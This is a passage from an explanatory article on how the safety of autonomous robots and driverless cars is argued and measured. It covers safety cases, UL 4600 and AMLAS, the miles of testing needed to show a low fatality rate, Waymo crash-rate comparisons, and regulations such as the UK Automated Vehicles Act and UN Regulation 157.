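| The assumptions hold in this corridor | Measured walking speeds and scanner trials | Children run, and there may be too few trials |
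| The robot stops if an assumption fails | Tests with planted faults | The monitor uses the same scanner |
| Avoiding contact is what people need | Patients and staff judge recorded runs | Someone may fall while jumping out of the way |

The claim about the assumptions is often the hardest to support. Suppose engineers walk toward the scanner 300 times and it detects them every time. A scanner that misses 1 percent of people would still do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The trials therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below 1 percent. If 200 people a day walk toward the robot, it could still miss almost two a day on average. Most would step aside, but the proof relied on the scanner detecting them.

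Showing a miss rate below one in a million this way would take about 3 million trials without a miss. Three sensors that each miss 1 percent of people would all miss the same person one time in a million if their misses were independent, but engineers would need separate evidence of that independence.

The proof is still useful because it covers every walking speed up to 1.5 meters per second and every moment at which a person might cross the 1.6-meter line, which trials can't do. Engineers can also use it to identify what to measure. If the hospital lays a new floor, they can test the brakes again and keep the rest of the derivation.

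However, a proof can't show that one collision in a million encounters is acceptable. Abeywickrama and colleagues list seven factors in trustworthiness, including robustness, security, governance, and attention to human values. A proof can support parts of the case for robustness and security, but it can't show that anyone at the hospital is accountable when the robot fails. It also can't ensure that people rely on the robot only for what it does well, as the evacuation experiment showed.

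### Standards for the argument

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The standard lists topics that the argument must address, with many examples of hazards and mistakes that engineers tend to forget. It also calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for performance and doesn't prescribe particular tests.

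UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold after release. For the robot's scanner, engineers could count how often the bumper touches something the scanner had not reported. If the count exceeds the limit, the claim about the scanner is wrong and the safety case needs revising, even if nobody was hurt.

The standard's flexibility suits products that work in very different ways, but it also lets two makers follow it while aiming for different levels of safety. Somebody else therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

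Researchers at the University of York developed a more detailed method, called AMLAS, for components that use machine learning. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Suppose a neural network recognizes people in the corridor robot's scans. The engineers would first derive a requirement for the network from the robot's stopping distance. They would then show that the training data include people in wheelchairs and scans taken in dim light, and test the network on data its developers had not used. Each stage adds to a safety case that links the network's accuracy to the assumption the proof needs, but this link holds only if test results on recorded scans carry over to the real corridor.

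A safety case can also become paperwork that people write to support a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Independent assessment is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the assessor can reject the argument.

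### Counting failure-free miles

Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but the people preparing the safety case relied on it too heavily. How much a clean record can prove is a statistical question, which Kalra and Paddock answered for automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − F)ⁿ

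US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no worse than this, its clean record must have had at most a 5 percent chance of happening if it were exactly this bad. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The figure also assumes that nobody dies. Extending the same calculation to allow for deaths gives:

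| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years. About 96 people would die during those miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety with respect to deaths or injuries before cars go on sale.

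Testing for less serious harms takes fewer miles because they happen more often. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show with the same confidence that it matches their rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a system could avoid minor collisions and still handle a rare high-speed situation badly.

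### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to compare their injury rates directly with those of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and takes its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

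The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published an outside study of Waymo's cars as a preprint in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo also publishes its own running totals, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers.

| Source | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
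|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries; 96% fewer intersection crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths; 82% fewer injury crashes |

The agreement between the company and an outside group is encouraging. The margin is also too large to be luck, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the IIHS study's main result runs from 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes. But the size of the reduction depends on which crashes researchers count. During the study period, US rules required companies to report even minor contact, whereas drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident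 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Applying the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles to different subsets of their data gives very different results:

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the study sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
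| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo, and the researchers chose the middle row partly to be cautious. Still, whether Waymo's record looks worse than that of human drivers or much better depends on how three people judged short and often partly redacted descriptions. Outcomes such as airbag deployments require less judgment, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which airbags deployed.

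Deaths are still too rare in this study to compare. At the human rate in the same areas, about 1.1 cars would have been in fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's newer total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used in the formula. The formula's death rate also covers the whole country, including freeways.

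Empty cars also complicate the injury comparisons. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

The comparison group also matters, because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. If sober, attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's crash rate would be 36 percent lower than theirs, instead of 68 percent lower. Before releasing software, Waymo compares it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. But nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate on real roads.

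Waymo says it uses a safety case, not its crash record, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether this process works. This division is sensible, although the public can inspect the crash data far more easily than the judgments in the safety case.

### When the software or the place changes

Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes the same chance of a death in every mile. A software update can change that chance, so miles driven before the update are direct evidence only about the old version.

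Waymo's cars drove an average of roughly 12 million driverless miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, a fleet needs nearly two years to drive 275 million miles. If it received new software every three months, each version would drive only about 37 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths on average over that distance, so a version with no deaths would provide very little evidence about how its death rate compares with theirs.

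Engineers can count miles driven before an update if they can show that the update didn't affect the behavior in question. This is easier when a small backup controller has stayed the same and its proof still applies. It is much harder after retraining a neural network, because any of the network's behavior may have changed.

A safety record from one place may not hold in another. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent above the human rate, based on only two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. The early result was probably noise, although the two Austin figures measure different kinds of crash. Neither figure comes from a city with heavy snow, and Waymo says its current cities get very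 little.

Crash records also leave out dangerous behavior that injures no one, such as the illegal school bus passings in Austin. Checking conformance to a formula that requires the car to stay stopped would have detected every one, so for this kind of danger it gives a warning before anyone is hurt.

### How regulators write the standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Careful and competent drivers are safer than the average driver, so none of the crash comparisons above can show that a fleet meets this standard.

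The Act also requires a vehicle to drive itself legally, which means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. That is a requirement with a stated probability, except that the Act doesn't state the probability. Engineers could write it for each trip as

P≥p [ □¬infraction ]

Somebody would still have to choose p and turn the traffic laws into formulas, with all the difficulties of deciding what "cut in" means.

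UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is much closer to a formal specification. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it when the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in meters per second. At 10 meters per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 meters. This gap is the distance the car closes in 0.35 seconds plus the distance it needs to brake at 6 meters per second squared. The regulation also includes assumptions about the environment, namely that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

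Covering city streets would take far too many such formulas. The UN's broader draft regulation on automated driving systems relies on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on the systems in use. The UN's vehicle-rules forum had scheduled a vote on the draft for June 2026.

In aviation, Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to show that a drone's control system obeys the same rules as a human pilot. The British Rules of the Air ran to about 15,000 words, so the researchers formalized only three passages. One requires an aircraft to have permission before it taxis at an airfield, which is easy to write:

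□(taxi → permission)

Another requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is danger of a collision. The turn is just as easy to formalize, but engineers have to decide what counts as danger. Sogokon and colleagues add that some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and nobody can yet write those as formulas. US drone guidance from 2022 also uses a statistical standard, under which the limit on acceptable risk should be no stricter than the accepted death rate in general aviation.

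| Standard | Parts that engineers could formalize | Parts that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| British law on automated vehicles | Specific traffic offenses; a limit on how often they happen | What a careful and competent driver would do in an unusual situation |
| UN lane-keeping regulation | Braking, distances and response times | Whether the listed situations cover the real dangers |
| Rules of the air | Right turns, permissions and separation distances | Whether the system is as skilled as a pilot |

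### Testing whether scores predict harm

Regulators could test whether safety cases are right to rely on conformance to a specification. Before each software release, an independent laboratory would test the new version in the same simulated drives and count how often it broke a fixed set of formally specified rules, such as those about following distance and stopped school buses. Researchers would then compare these counts with injury crashes per million miles after release.

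Suppose one version breaks the formulas twice as often as another, and the scores are a good guide, so that it also causes twice as many injury crashes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version must drive about

m = 7.84 (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

million miles, where r₁ and r₂ are the two crash rates per million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the worse version had 1.34, each would need about 35 million miles, or three months of driving at Waymo's recent average. For crashes with serious injuries, which Waymo reports at about 0.01 per million miles, each version would need more than 2 billion miles and about 16 years.

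The versions would have to drive on similar streets, and the scores would have to predict later injuries better than the previous version's crash record does. The laboratory should keep some of the simulated drives secret. Otherwise makers could tune their software to pass the simulated drives, and the scores would improve without the cars becoming safer.

US data can't yet support this test for the whole industry. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, but could not tell whether that was many or few for the distance driven. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring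 as fleets expand.

If the scores predicted injuries across several companies and cities, regulators would have good reason to rely on them for a new version with no injury record. If they didn't, makers should release each version to a small fleet first and expand the fleet only as they collect more injury data. Serious injuries and deaths are too rare for either approach to measure directly in time. For those, regulators will have to rely on the safety case and on people with the authority to reject it.
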